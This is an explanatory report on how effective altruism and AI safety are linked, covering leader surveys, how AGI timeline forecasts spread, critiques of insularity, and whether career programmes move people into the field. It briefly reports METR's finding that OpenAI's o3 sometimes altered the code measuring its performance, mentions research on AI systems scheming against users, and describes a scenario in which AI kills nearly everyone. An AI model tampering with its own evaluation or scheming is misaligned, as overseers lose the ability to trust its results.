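CEA's staff have asked leaders several times how closely effective altruism and AI safety should be linked. In 2023 Justen, Base and Li sent questions to 54 AI safety experts at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, and 19 replied. A majority agreed that most organisations that use effective altruism in their branding should stop doing so if they wanted to contribute to AI safety. Most also thought engaging with the movement generally improved a person's AI safety work, because it taught them to reason carefully, take risks seriously and set priorities. They also saw disadvantages, including an association with cults and a tendency to steer promising researchers into abstract or unproductive work.

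Justen and colleagues described the results as the views of experts well known to CEA's experienced staff, and warned that CEA is less likely to know experts who think the movement does harm. The experts disagreed widely about how much of effective altruism's money and talent should go to AI safety over the next year or two. They were asked in the questionnaire to assume that the current share was 30%, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 100%. Two of them worried about the link between the brands of effective altruism and AI safety if the movement devoted nearly all its resources to AI safety.

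The invitees to the 2023 forum rated similar statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| AI safety work should include many more people who are not into effective altruism | 5.7 |
| Most EA outreach should discuss AI safety as a cause | 5.6 |
| Most AI safety outreach should not present EA ideas or assume an EA framework | 5.4 |
| The top 20 universities should have separate EA and AI safety groups | 5.4 |
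| Some EA principles should be a core part of the AI safety field | 4.6 |

On average, leaders wanted effective altruists to keep talking about AI safety, but didn't want people promoting AI safety to bring up effective altruism. This makes sense if the movement's name puts people off. Students interested in AI risk could learn about it without having to form an opinion on bednets or Sam Bankman-Fried, and those who cared about global poverty would not have to spend a term on AI. The experts also favoured separate groups for AI safety and effective altruism at the top 20 universities, but were unsure about extending this to the top 100 or having separate offices.

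Invitees who wanted more distance between effective altruism and AI safety argued that confusing the two harms both, and that the movement's view of AI safety is too narrow. One warned against changing names for bad reasons and wanted effective altruists to acknowledge their history, including the fraud at FTX.

Ordinary members had similar concerns. Michel Justen, who summarised the 36 replies to the community questionnaire, counted seven people who wanted effective altruism and AI safety kept distinct and five who feared that a close link would make the public or policymakers suspicious of AI safety. Some said AI had come to dominate the movement so heavily that people working on other causes had a hard time. One suggested asking students in university groups whether they felt pressured to prioritise a particular cause. As Justen says, the sample is far too small to represent the community.

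In 2024 Rethink Priorities put the same statements to 25 people at the forum. They still strongly supported separate student groups and bringing in people from outside the movement. But agreement that "we should promote AI safety ideas more than other EA ideas" had fallen by more than one point on the seven-point scale, and slightly more people now disagreed than agreed. Those who disagreed felt more strongly than those who agreed, most of whom agreed only somewhat.

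A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), but a change in who attended could well explain it. In 2024 CEA invited some people because they worked in communications or fundraising. Leaders' preferred share of resources for AI fell over the same year, from 47% to 27%, although the 2024 questionnaire split the total between many more causes. Both falls could mean that leaders had come to prioritise AI less, or that CEA had invited people who already gave it less priority. Comparing only those who answered in both years would help to distinguish these explanations, although there may be very few of them.

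### From a memo to a public argument

CEA encourages guests at the forum to publish their memos, which lets people who weren't there object. The best-known example is MacAskill's "Effective altruism in the age of AGI", which he wrote for the 2025 forum and then posted on the EA Forum. He argued that the movement should take on the whole task of making the transition to a world with AGI go well. It would keep working on global health, animal welfare and AI safety, but add neglected subjects such as concentration of power and the character and welfare of AI systems.

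A few months later, the Summit's guests gave their highest scores to human takeover and better futures, and guests wrote in several memos that AI companies were shaping the character of their systems without enough thought. These views closely match MacAskill's, but that doesn't show he persuaded anyone. He may have put into words what many of the guests already believed, and AI companies had given everybody new reasons to think about power.

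*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a mid-2026 post by the head of the think tank CeSIA, argues that AI safety needs people who will talk to policymakers more than it needs further papers. It estimates that AI governance in the US has 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and complains that many think tanks discuss extinction in private but leave it out of their public documents. The post cites the Summit survey as evidence that "AI safety leaders" put advocacy, policy and governance first.

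The respondents had said which fields most needed significantly more resources, a narrower claim than saying which matter most. The post doesn't rely on the survey alone, and its writer admits an interest, since CeSIA does this kind of advocacy. But a reader who sees only the citation won't learn that the leaders were 59 volunteers from an invited group, or that some of them may have misunderstood the neighbouring question about resources.

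### The argument over closed meetings

The first argument for making these meetings invitation-only is that small groups work better than large ones on hard problems, so somebody has to choose who attends. People may also speak more freely about a funder's mistakes or a weak organisation when nobody will quote them, although outsiders can't easily check whether they do.

Some organisations also want privacy because of the movement's reputation. After the 2019 forum, a reader asked CEA which organisations on a list had sent someone. A CEA employee was ready to answer until one of the organisations asked him not to. He declined to answer for any of them, because naming the others would have given that one away. He said that organisations that work mostly outside the movement may not want a public link to it.

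The reader rejected this, arguing that people outside effective altruism rarely read the EA Forum and would hardly be shocked to learn that an organisation had been invited to an event. The reader said CEA should either keep such a meeting secret or disclose it fully, instead of showing "some trappings of transparency". A MIRI employee who hadn't attended replied that it would be a shame if an all-or-nothing rule led CEA to stop publishing what people had said there. Full secrecy would have left outsiders worse off, since Reese, Kulveit and others could criticise the guest lists only because the surveys were published.

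CEA has since become more open, publishing the names of most of the 2023 invitees and a list for 2024, but members still want more transparency. In the 2023 community questionnaire, they gave an average of 5.1 out of 7 to the statement that the movement's leaders and organisations should be more transparent. Several asked for a clearer account of who makes decisions, and two wanted elections for some leadership posts. In 2026 a reader of the Summit results asked what the Summit was, after searching for its name and finding only those results and something about the 2023 event.

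Privacy matters more when funders attend. In an anonymous survey before the 2023 forum, 23 invitees rated how much their organisation ends up deferring to Open Philanthropy on its priorities, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally). The average was 4.4, compared with 2.1 for deference to CEA. People who depend on a funder can learn its priorities informally at these meetings, while applicants who weren't invited have to infer them from its website.

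CEA could answer many of the complaints without revealing anyone's conversations. It could publish a guest list that leaves out people who need privacy, a survey report that gives the number of people invited and separates early answers from late ones, and a page of notes on what the sessions covered. After CEA announced the 2024 forum, one reader asked only for a comment under the post saying what the group thought the biggest challenges were.

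## How do particular claims about AI spread through the community?

*AGI timelines* are estimates of when AI will be able to do most work that people do. They are the easiest claims about AI to trace through the community, because forecasters give a year and other people repeat it. They also affect people's plans, since someone who expects AGI in 2030 has less reason to start a six-year PhD than someone who expects it in 2060.

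### One forecast and its retellings

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted a draft report on LessWrong that forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI. Nobody knew how much computation this would take, so she looked for comparisons in biology, which she called anchors.

One anchor is the computation that a human brain does while a person grows up and learns a profession. Suppose a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. Thirty-odd years last about a billion (10^9) seconds, so the total before any adjustments is:

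10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 calculations

A machine might need far more than this, because evolution had already shaped the brain before the person was born. Cotra's most demanding anchor therefore counts the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the whole of evolution, which comes to about 10^41. She weighted the anchors, then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, methods would improve and budgets would grow. Her median, the date by which she gave even odds, was about 2050.

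The extremes differ by a factor of 10^17, so the answer depends heavily on the weights, which Cotra had to choose by judgement. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the computation a brain uses is weak evidence of how much a machine built differently would need. In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world, and progress had been faster than she expected.

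By then the forecast had reached many people who had never read the report. Holden Karnofsky summarised it for general readers in 2021, in a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. He gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. He said his numbers also drew on other reports by his staff and on a survey of AI researchers. 80,000 Hours interviewed both of them on its podcast and cited both in its 2022 guide to AI risk.

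Much of what a student would find in the guide, the essays and the interviews came from Cotra's report, but the student might think that several people had separately arrived at similar dates. Cotra's reasoning also gets lost when people repeat only a year. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a 2022 forum post, asks people who haven't formed their own view to name their source instead of just saying "median 2040".

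### *AI 2027*

The best-known AI forecast of recent years spread as a story. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes the next few years almost month by month. In it, AI systems take over coding in early 2027, then speed up AI research, and are vastly more capable than people by the end of the year. The scenario has two endings, and in one of them the AI systems kill nearly everyone.

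80,000 Hours made the AI 2027 scenario the subject of the first video on a new channel, and the video drew millions of views. Many people took away a date from the title that was earlier than its authors' median forecasts for AGI. Kokotajlo had thought 2027 was roughly the single most likely year, but by publication his median was 2028, and some of his co-authors expected AGI later still.

In June 2025, a blogger who writes as titotal showed that one of the curves in the forecasting model behind the scenario reached infinity within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. A critic on the EA Forum called this an example of the community's habit of putting made-up numbers into a simple model and presenting the scary result as a forecast, and thought a bad model could be worse than none because it looks rigorous. The AI Futures Project responded publicly to titotal and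 changed the model.

In February 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland also graded the scenario's predictions. They judged that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of their less precise predictions for 2025 were on track. The scenario covers about 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027, so at 65% of the pace the same progress would take about 51 months (33 ÷ 0.65), until the middle of 2029. In December 2025 the project had moved its forecasts several years later, and in April 2026 it moved them earlier again. Someone who learned "2027" from the video and never checked again would have missed both changes.

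People can also mistake a plan for a prediction. One EA Forum user gives about even odds that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, but prefers to work on scenarios where this happens sooner because they are more dangerous and leave less time to prepare. A colleague who knows only what this user works on may conclude that they expect AGI almost immediately.

### Whom do people defer to?

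In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered a short survey about whom they deferred to on AI timelines. They ranked the three people they deferred to most, and could name themselves if they relied on their own view. The organisers published the results in March 2023.

Respondents most often named themselves and Cotra, each at least twice as often as anybody else. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, the researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy, came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below them. Giving first choices more weight than third choices barely changed the results. The organisers also tried counting Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano as one group, because their forecasts rested on similar assumptions.

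The survey didn't ask how often the people on this list defer to others themselves, so that is unknown. Karnofsky's use of Cotra's report is one clear case. A commenter suspected that some of the less popular names also took their dates from the popular ones, which would mean there was more deference than the results show.

The number who named themselves may be too high as well. Several readers thought people would be reluctant to admit, even anonymously, that they had no view of their own. One respondent, who thought he had probably claimed to have one, later wrote that he really had confusion, some disagreements with other people's methods, and beliefs he had picked up from the people around him. He had realised that those people were all deferring to the same few forecasters. He still felt drawn to Cotra's forecast of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five to seven years, even though he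 would have given their methods less weight if he had come across them fresh.

The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical of forum users. They also answered a month before ChatGPT came out and well before *AI 2027*, and would probably name different people today. The survey is therefore better evidence that a few people can influence a community's AI timelines than of who those people are now.

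*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, which advertised the survey, gives examples of clearer ways to report a timeline. For example, someone might say that they put their own numbers into Cotra's model after half an hour's thought and got 2030, but don't know whether they accept all its assumptions. A listener then knows not to count 2030 as a new forecast.

### Why agreement can mislead

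Sensible people can reach a wrong conclusion together if they speak in turn and take account of what others have said. Suppose each person has looked at some evidence on whether AGI will come soon, and each person's evidence has a two-in-three chance of pointing to the right answer. The first two people say "soon". The third person's evidence points to "late", but it is reasonable for them to say "soon" as well, because the two earlier opinions outweigh their own evidence. The same reasoning applies to everyone who speaks after that, even if the first two people were wrong.

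Economists call this an *information cascade*. The first two people will both be wrong one time in nine (1/3 × 1/3), and then everyone who follows will be wrong too. A hundred people in the cascade have no more information than the first two had. If the hundred had written down their own evidence before hearing anyone else's, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand times.

Real discussions are messier, because people give reasons and some of them enjoy disagreeing. What matters is how far their errors go together. Suppose n people each make an estimate, their errors are equally large on average, and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. The average of their estimates is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent people:

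effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective sample size is n when everyone's errors are independent (r = 0) and falls to 1 when everyone makes the same error (r = 1).

Take the 59 people who answered the survey at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, and assume that r is 0.3:

59 ÷ (1 + 58 × 0.3) = 59 ÷ 18.4 ≈ 3.2

If the correlation between their forecasts is 0.3, their average date for AGI is about as informative as the average of three independent forecasts. Adding more people like them would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 3.3 at that correlation. If the correlation were 0.1, their average would be about as informative as that of nine independent forecasts.

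Nobody has measured r for this group, and the figure of 0.3 is only an illustration. Measuring it would require many forecasts by the same people on questions whose answers are now known.

An average of people's estimates is less accurate when they share mistakes, such as a wrong weight in a model that everybody used. Inviting people who use other models, or who distrust models, can therefore improve the average more than inviting many more people from the same network. People who agree because they have seen the same good evidence don't necessarily have highly correlated errors.

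### Voting and prizes

Readers of the EA Forum and LessWrong can object to a forecast directly underneath it, but votes affect which posts and objections they see. Both sites run on the same software, which lets readers vote posts up or down, and a post's total is called its *karma*. The front page favours posts with high karma and gradually moves older ones down. Users also earn karma when others upvote their writing, and users with more karma get stronger votes. On LessWrong, a strong vote from a well-established user can count nine times as much as a newcomer's ordinary vote.

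A post with low karma in its first hours may miss most of its possible readers. One EA Forum user wrote that they rarely click on anything below 15 karma, although such posts made up more than half of their front page. Established users' preferences influence what newcomers read, which may in turn shape how newcomers vote.

Users are supposed to give karma to posts worth reading, whether or not they agree with them. On comments, they can vote separately on agreement, which lets them disagree with a good argument without making it less visible. They don't always keep the two votes separate. When a comment defending faster AI development fell below zero, another user who found it unpersuasive still thought it deserved a hearing and asked people to use the disagree button instead. Criticism can also rise to the top, as Karnofsky's attack on the Singularity Institute did in 2012.

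Critics have more than votes to worry about. Two researchers who criticised the methods of existential-risk research in 2021 wrote that they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over their paper. Some of the arguments were about whether funders would turn against them. A commenter who was about to start work at Open Philanthropy thought that people had supported the decision to write the paper more than its content. A community can welcome critics and still honestly find a particular criticism weak, but a junior researcher who reads the story may decide to keep quiet.

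Two funders have tried to change these incentives by paying for counter-arguments. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which gave away Sam Bankman-Fried's money, published estimates of a 20% chance that AGI would arrive by 2043 and a 15% chance that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe if AGI came by 2070. It offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who substantially changed these estimates. FTX went bankrupt that November, before the deadline for entries, and the fund never awarded the main prizes.

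Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest on similar questions in 2023 and paid out $225,000. Basil Halperin and two co-authors shared one of the top prizes for arguing that financial markets weren't expecting AGI within 30 years. They reasoned that investors who expected either extinction or enormous growth would save less, and long-term interest rates would be high. Quintin Pope won the other top prize for criticising an argument that evolution gives reason to expect AI to turn suddenly against its makers. Most of the other winners also argued that the danger was smaller or less certain than many in the community believed.

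Open Philanthropy published no revised probabilities with the awards, so outsiders can't tell whether the essays changed its views. The contest shows that a funder will pay for arguments that its own cause is less urgent. But Open Philanthropy also chose the questions, the judges and the winners, and a critic who rejected its whole way of thinking might never have entered.

### The community seen from outside

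"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, is the most detailed outside study of how these ideas spread. It appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the online journal First Monday. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she began the work in 2022 because Bankman-Fried's money seemed likely to give a small, tight-knit community much more influence.

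The team started with the Future Fund's grants, as Ahmed explained in Overthink's *Episode 101*, and looked at who did AI safety work, what they had studied and which books they read. They then examined four channels through which the community recruits people and produces knowledge. According to the abstract published by Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, these are:

- online community-building, through career advice and web forums
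- AI forecasting
- AI safety research
- prize competitions

Ahmed and her colleagues argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one *epistemic community*, meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. Each channel for spreading ideas within the community strengthens the others. For example, a student might find a career guide, follow its links to a forecast, write a forum post in response and win a prize that pays for more research. Members then take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and bring the community's ideas with them. Ahmed's team concludes that outsiders need to understand the community's culture to judge its claims, because its moral convictions and its claims to knowledge are closely linked.

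Ahmed also says some people joined without realising it. She told Hendrix that computer science professors took Future Fund money to free themselves from a term's teaching and thought of it as just another grant. She has seen forum users advise each other not to mention a project's link to effective altruism, and would like the disclosure people expect when the tobacco industry funds research.

The study shows how claims can spread, but not how many people changed their minds because of any one channel. Because it starts from grant records, it also focuses more on people who got money than on those who read the same posts and lost interest. The editors of the special issue told Hendrix that its contributors reviewed one another's papers, partly because earlier reviewers had found this kind of work too negative. Reviewers who share an outlook can miss the same weaknesses, which is also the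 usual complaint about research on LessWrong.

Ahmed thinks policymakers are spending time on speculative risks that they could spend on present harms. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of influential people in AI come from AI safety, and that readers may take their views for the expert consensus.

When somebody posted the study's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, one reader complained of struggling to find the main point. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes the study more seriously and accepts that close networks and heavy reliance on reputation could lead everyone to think alike. It proposes that researchers publish their materials, document their methods and disclose the results of attempts to find flaws in their work, so that outsiders can check claims without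 trusting the group.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) gives some reason to doubt that everyone thinks alike. Its author interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, asking them to answer from their own understanding and avoid deferring to others. They were more divided than an outsider might suppose. Seventeen people can't represent the field, and those who tried not to defer may not have succeeded. But if people answering a questionnaire were never asked to separate their own views from other people's, they would look more united than they are.

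### Is it reasonable to defer?

Most people have to rely on someone else's judgment about AGI. A nurse deciding where to donate can't repeat Cotra's months of research, and her own guess would probably be worse than Cotra's. This deference is reasonable if the source is well informed and open about its reasoning, and if the person relying on it would notice if the source's view changed.

The community's forecasters have been unusually open. Cotra let readers put their own numbers into her model, Yudkowsky publicly rejected her whole approach, and the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts after critics found real faults. Most institutions don't publish the probabilities behind their decisions, which makes their mistakes harder to identify.

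Some of the community's early warnings about AI have also proved at least partly right. In 2021, before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo posted a year-by-year forecast of the period up to 2026, which readers have since found strikingly accurate in many places. In 2016, Karnofsky worried that a system rewarded for a high score might learn to tamper with the score, and this has since happened on a small scale. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes altered the code that was meant to measure its performance.

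Mainstream researchers' forecasts have also moved closer to the community's. AI Impacts, a research group with ties to effective altruism, ran the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The researchers' combined forecasts for human-level performance were one to five decades earlier than in the 2022 survey, depending on the question. By the end of 2023, people who had dismissed the community's dates because experts expected AGI much later had less reason to do so, though the survey doesn't show that those dates are right.

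People remember such successes better than the failures. A long-standing member of the EA Forum suspects that stories about the community being right early, especially on AI, owe a lot to selective memory. A fair assessment would include every dated prediction, even the dull ones, as the AI Futures Project has tried to do for its own.

### Insularity from academia

In most sciences, a claim has to get past reviewers who don't know its author. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that AI safety researchers have built a separate system of training programmes, funders and places to publish, and have lost some of that scrutiny. Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, also pays for much of the work the article criticises, so Transformer had little financial reason to publish the criticism.

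The separation began partly because academics weren't interested. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most of them considered alignment research "very fringe". Universities also lack the computing power to train the largest models, and a conference paper takes at least three months to appear. Many researchers therefore post their results on LessWrong or as preprints, where colleagues can respond within hours. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons people outside academia gave him for not publishing in the usual places: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write academic papers, or were too busy.

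Transformer describes several problems. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety rediscover existing methods because they don't read the literature. Funders and researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often live and work together, so they can mistake groupthink for truth. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on whether AI systems scheme against their users with 1970s research on ape language, in which researchers who badly wanted chimpanzees to talk read too much into their signs. Summerfield and colleagues take the risk of scheming seriously and ask for stricter experiments.

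*Whose Safety?* (2026) makes a more extreme version of the charge. It agrees that the community is insular and grew up mostly outside universities, and it follows Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two prominent critics, in tracing the field's ideas to the eugenics movement. Even if that history were right, it wouldn't help us predict when AGI will arrive. Insularity is more relevant to forecasts, because outsiders are more likely to notice an assumption that everyone in the community shares.

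This criticism may be becoming outdated. Applications to MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and students now ask computer science departments for supervisors in the subject. Peer review in machine learning is also a poor standard, since some overworked reviewers have used ChatGPT to do their reviews. Universities don't guarantee independence either. A reader commented under the article in Transformer that anyone who can't pay for their own research has to fit it to the preferences of a company, a university or a funder.

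These points apply better to laboratory research than to timelines. Reviewers can rerun an experiment on a model, but few academics work on when AGI will arrive. The most influential forecasts came out as a draft on LessWrong and a story on a website. People who expect AGI soon are also less willing to wait for review. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing papers.

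## Do gatherings and career advice change what people do?

Conferences, student groups and advice calls exist partly to move people who worry about AI into AI safety work. The cleanest test of whether they succeed would be to choose among applicants by lottery, but the main studies instead asked people already doing the work what had led them to it. Their answers show what they credit for their move into the field, which is weaker evidence about what they would have done otherwise.

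### Open Philanthropy's survey of 2020

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who worked on longtermist causes or were interested in doing so. Rose says in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the aim was to learn which recruitment efforts had worked, so that Open Philanthropy could make better grants.

Only people with an invitation could take part. Advisers in fields such as AI safety research and biosecurity recommended people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good. As a benchmark, Rose asked advisers whether they would give up a one-off donation of $150,000 to their second-favourite organisation to keep a person they recommended in the field. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied. Each got $200 for what was probably about three hours' work.

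Too few people refused to have distorted the results much, but the choice of whom to invite could have. Some advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about, and all of them recommended people they already knew. Someone who went to a retreat, tried AI safety for a year and then left the field would probably not have been invited. Rose describes the data as primarily about success stories.

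The survey began with an open question in which respondents thought back to their teenage years and listed whatever had increased the good they expected to do, compared with peers of similar ability and background. They then picked the four most important items. The 867 answers ranged from medical school to a supportive family, and just under half were clearly linked to effective altruism or neighbouring movements.

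Only after that did respondents see a list of 34 organisations, written works, groups and forums, and rate how much each had helped or hindered them. Rose turned the ratings into points:

| Rating | Points if it helped | Points if it hindered |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly | 1 | −1 |
| Moderately | 3 | −3 |
| A lot (at most three items) | 10 | −10 |

A blog that slightly helped ten people therefore scored the same as a workshop that helped one person a lot. Respondents also named the three items on the list that had helped them most.

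Organisations got 60–70% of the credit on these measures, books and other writings 20–30%, and groups and forums 10–20%. The list didn't include conversations, but many respondents mentioned them in the open question. When Rose included them, organisations got roughly 40% of the credit, particular people 30%, writings 15%, and groups and forums 10%. A few individuals who had mainly given advice or introduced people to each other got as much credit as whole organisations.

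Seven items did well on every measure of influence that Rose used: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. Most of the Centre's points came from the EA Global and EAGx conferences, and this is the survey's best evidence that conferences influence people. But fewer than 8% of respondents named the Centre among the four most important influences in their lives.

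The closest thing to a result for retreats is how the Center for Applied Rationality scored for its workshops, including the AIRCS workshops it ran with MIRI. It ranked near the top on some measures and well down on others.

University groups earned 65–75% of the points that went to local groups of all kinds, and the four at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard earned 40–55%. Those universities admit many students who would have had influential careers anyway. The survey asked respondents to compare themselves with similar peers, but a student can't easily tell how much of their later success they owe to a reading group.

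### How much did the wording matter?

Open Philanthropy ranked first or second among the 34 items when respondents chose from the list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they had to think of influences themselves. Open Philanthropy ran the survey and could see who gave each answer. Some respondents may also have credited it for organisations it funded. Rose advises readers to mostly ignore its ranking.

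Local groups moved the other way, ranking first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours on the open questions, but fourth or seventh on the list. Rose also looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth had contradicted themselves. They had put an item from the list among the four biggest influences on their lives, then left it out of their top three. People who are asked whether an organisation helped them may, without noticing, answer whether they like it. Rose recommends giving each measure about equal weight.

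The scores also depend on the funder's opinion of the respondents. Advisers gave each person a weight for the expected value of their career, and Rose mostly relied on the weighted results. OpenAI scored much higher with the weights than without them, because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that OpenAI had helped them. Weighting changed most other results only moderately.

Despite all this, the finding that no single effort dominated is fairly safe. Rose and Claire Zabel, who led the project, had thought a handful of efforts might be over a hundred times as influential as the rest. The highest-scoring effort got about 40 times as many points as the lowest, and none got more than 10% of the total. People seem to credit a mixture of influences, so an organiser who credits one event with someone's whole career is probably overstating its effect.

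### Later surveys

Open Philanthropy's team repeated the exercise in 2023 with staff of AI companies and of technical, policy and training organisations, and with some people early in their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 60% of them, unprompted, listed a programme or organisation the team was funding among their top four influences. University groups were the most common, at 25%.

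The 60% figure doesn't necessarily mean that funded programmes deserve most of the credit. If everyone listed four influences and those 60% each named one funded programme, such programmes would make up only 15% of the influences listed (0.60 × 1/4). The percentage also depends on how much the team funds. If one funder paid for every university group, every student who named a group as an influence would count towards that funder's percentage.

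The EA Survey has a much larger sample and doesn't depend on advisers' recommendations. In 2020, 50.7% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important for getting them involved in effective altruism, according to a comment on the EA Forum. But someone can get involved by donating or joining a group, so the figure doesn't measure how many people changed jobs.

Only 5–10% of attendees answer the follow-up survey that the Centre for Effective Altruism sends after its conferences. Suppose 1,000 people attend, 60 reply, and 30 of those say the conference changed their career plans. The true number could be anything from 30, if none of the 940 who didn't reply changed their plans, to 970, if all of them did. Choosing 100 attendees at random and phoning them until nearly all had answered would be far more informative than relying on the 60 who chose to reply.

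### Courses and fellowships

Training programmes can track what participants do afterwards more easily than conferences can, because they have fewer participants and know them better. Two of the best known are BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory online courses, and MATS, which places people with experienced AI safety researchers for several months.

MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and 10% founded an AI safety organisation, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field. The review also cites Chris Clay, who gives a figure of around 80% for several technical and governance programmes combined and lists reasons to doubt it.

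Many fellowship alumni who work in AI safety might have found such work without the fellowship, so their employment rate doesn't measure its effect. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so those who get in are likely to be very able and already keen to work in the field. A 2024 MATS report pointed to a substantial counterfactual effect, but grateful alumni may overestimate how much a fellowship helped them.

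Fellowships are unusually well placed to measure whether they change people's careers. Some receive thousands of applications per round, and reviewers can spend only a short time on each, so luck probably decides many borderline cases. A programme could therefore compare the people it barely accepted with those it barely rejected, two or three years later. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second worked on AI safety, the fellowship would have added about 20 AI safety careers for every 100 borderline fellows. The effect might be smaller for the strongest candidates, who have more offers elsewhere.

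Introductory courses are harder to judge, because people usually need several more steps before they get a job. Some who finished BlueDot's course complained that they had expected it to lead into research but then got stuck. Those who do get a job may have gone through a university group, BlueDot, EA Global and MATS. All four can truthfully list the same person as a success, so a funder who adds up their reports will count one career four times.

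### Where did people go, and how many are there?

People who move into AI safety mostly join non-profit research and policy organisations, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or teams inside AI companies. Government jobs are the hardest to get from abroad. Employers may require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and the work is mostly in capitals such as Washington. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for policy work and gives a guess of several hundred graduates a year between them.

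There is no reliable count of the whole field for 2026, and the review found no high-quality count from after 2023. In 2025, Stephen McAleese made a rougher estimate of about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them technical, compared with about 400 in total in 2022. Broader definitions give a few thousand. It is a matter of judgement whether to include a security engineer at an AI company, or an academic who studies the reliability of neural networks but has never thought about human extinction.

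Research fellowships alone should produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, according to the review. If 80% of them started working on AI safety, that would be 1,600 to 2,000 people, more than McAleese's estimate for the whole field a year earlier. Some people do more than one fellowship, so there are fewer individuals than graduates, and the field may have grown a lot since his count. But unless it has grown enormously, the average fellowship can't place its graduates as well as MATS does. The review's author also thinks the average may be below 80%, particularly for short or remote programmes.

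### 80,000 Hours concentrates on AGI

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus its new work on helping people make the transition to artificial general intelligence go well. It would keep its existing articles on other causes online. It had already ranked AI risk first for years, but it would now do much less to help people who prioritised other causes.

80,000 Hours' main reason was urgency, as its staff thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030. Someone who starts a medical degree in 2025 will barely have qualified by then, so advice whose benefits are spread over a 40-year career loses much of its value if the most important decisions come in the first five years. 80,000 Hours also thought that far too few people were working on AI risk, and that it was well placed to find more.

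Several effective altruists, including some who worked on AI, objected on the EA Forum that a movement uncertain about which cause matters most shouldn't let its central organisations commit to one. The EA Survey strengthens their case. Half of the movement's members credit one organisation with helping them get involved, so a change in what it offers newcomers could change who joins. Students who want to work on malaria can still go to Probably Good, a smaller careers charity that covers many causes, but they may not have heard of it.

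Whether 80,000 Hours was right to change its focus depends mostly on how urgent AI risk is. The change could be worth the losses to other causes if AGI arrives around 2030 and extra people make it safer. But if AGI arrives in 2050, 80,000 Hours will have given up years of introducing people to the whole range of causes because it expected AGI two decades too early.

There is little evidence so far of how the change has affected careers. The organisation's *AI 2027* video was very popular, but that doesn't show that viewers changed jobs. The last EA Survey came before the change, so it can't show whether fewer newcomers now come to effective altruism through other causes.

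Some members already thought that 80,000 Hours' influence did harm. A commenter on *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* accepts that this influence has been tremendous but denies that it is the same as doing good, and thinks 80,000 Hours has drawn people away from very promising careers in other causes by telling them they would do more good in AI safety. Moss points out that people who don't put longtermist causes first also report getting useful contacts and ideas, among other benefits, from 80,000 Hours. Both can be right, since the same adviser may give one person a helpful introduction and talk another out of a career in global health.

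### Should people join AI companies?

The same commenter often hears a second complaint, that many people influenced by effective altruism now make AI more capable, and that 80,000 Hours is probably more responsible for this than any other organisation. The commenter doesn't say how many people this involves. The complaint would matter even to somebody who otherwise agrees with 80,000 Hours, because one career that speeds up dangerous AI could cancel out several that make it safer.

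80,000 Hours has long suggested that some people take jobs at leading AI companies. Safety researchers there can work on the most advanced models before anyone outside sees them, and may be able to influence decisions. Critics reply that safety staff also make the company look responsible, that their research can help produce a better product, and that high pay and friendly colleagues may change their opinion of the risks.

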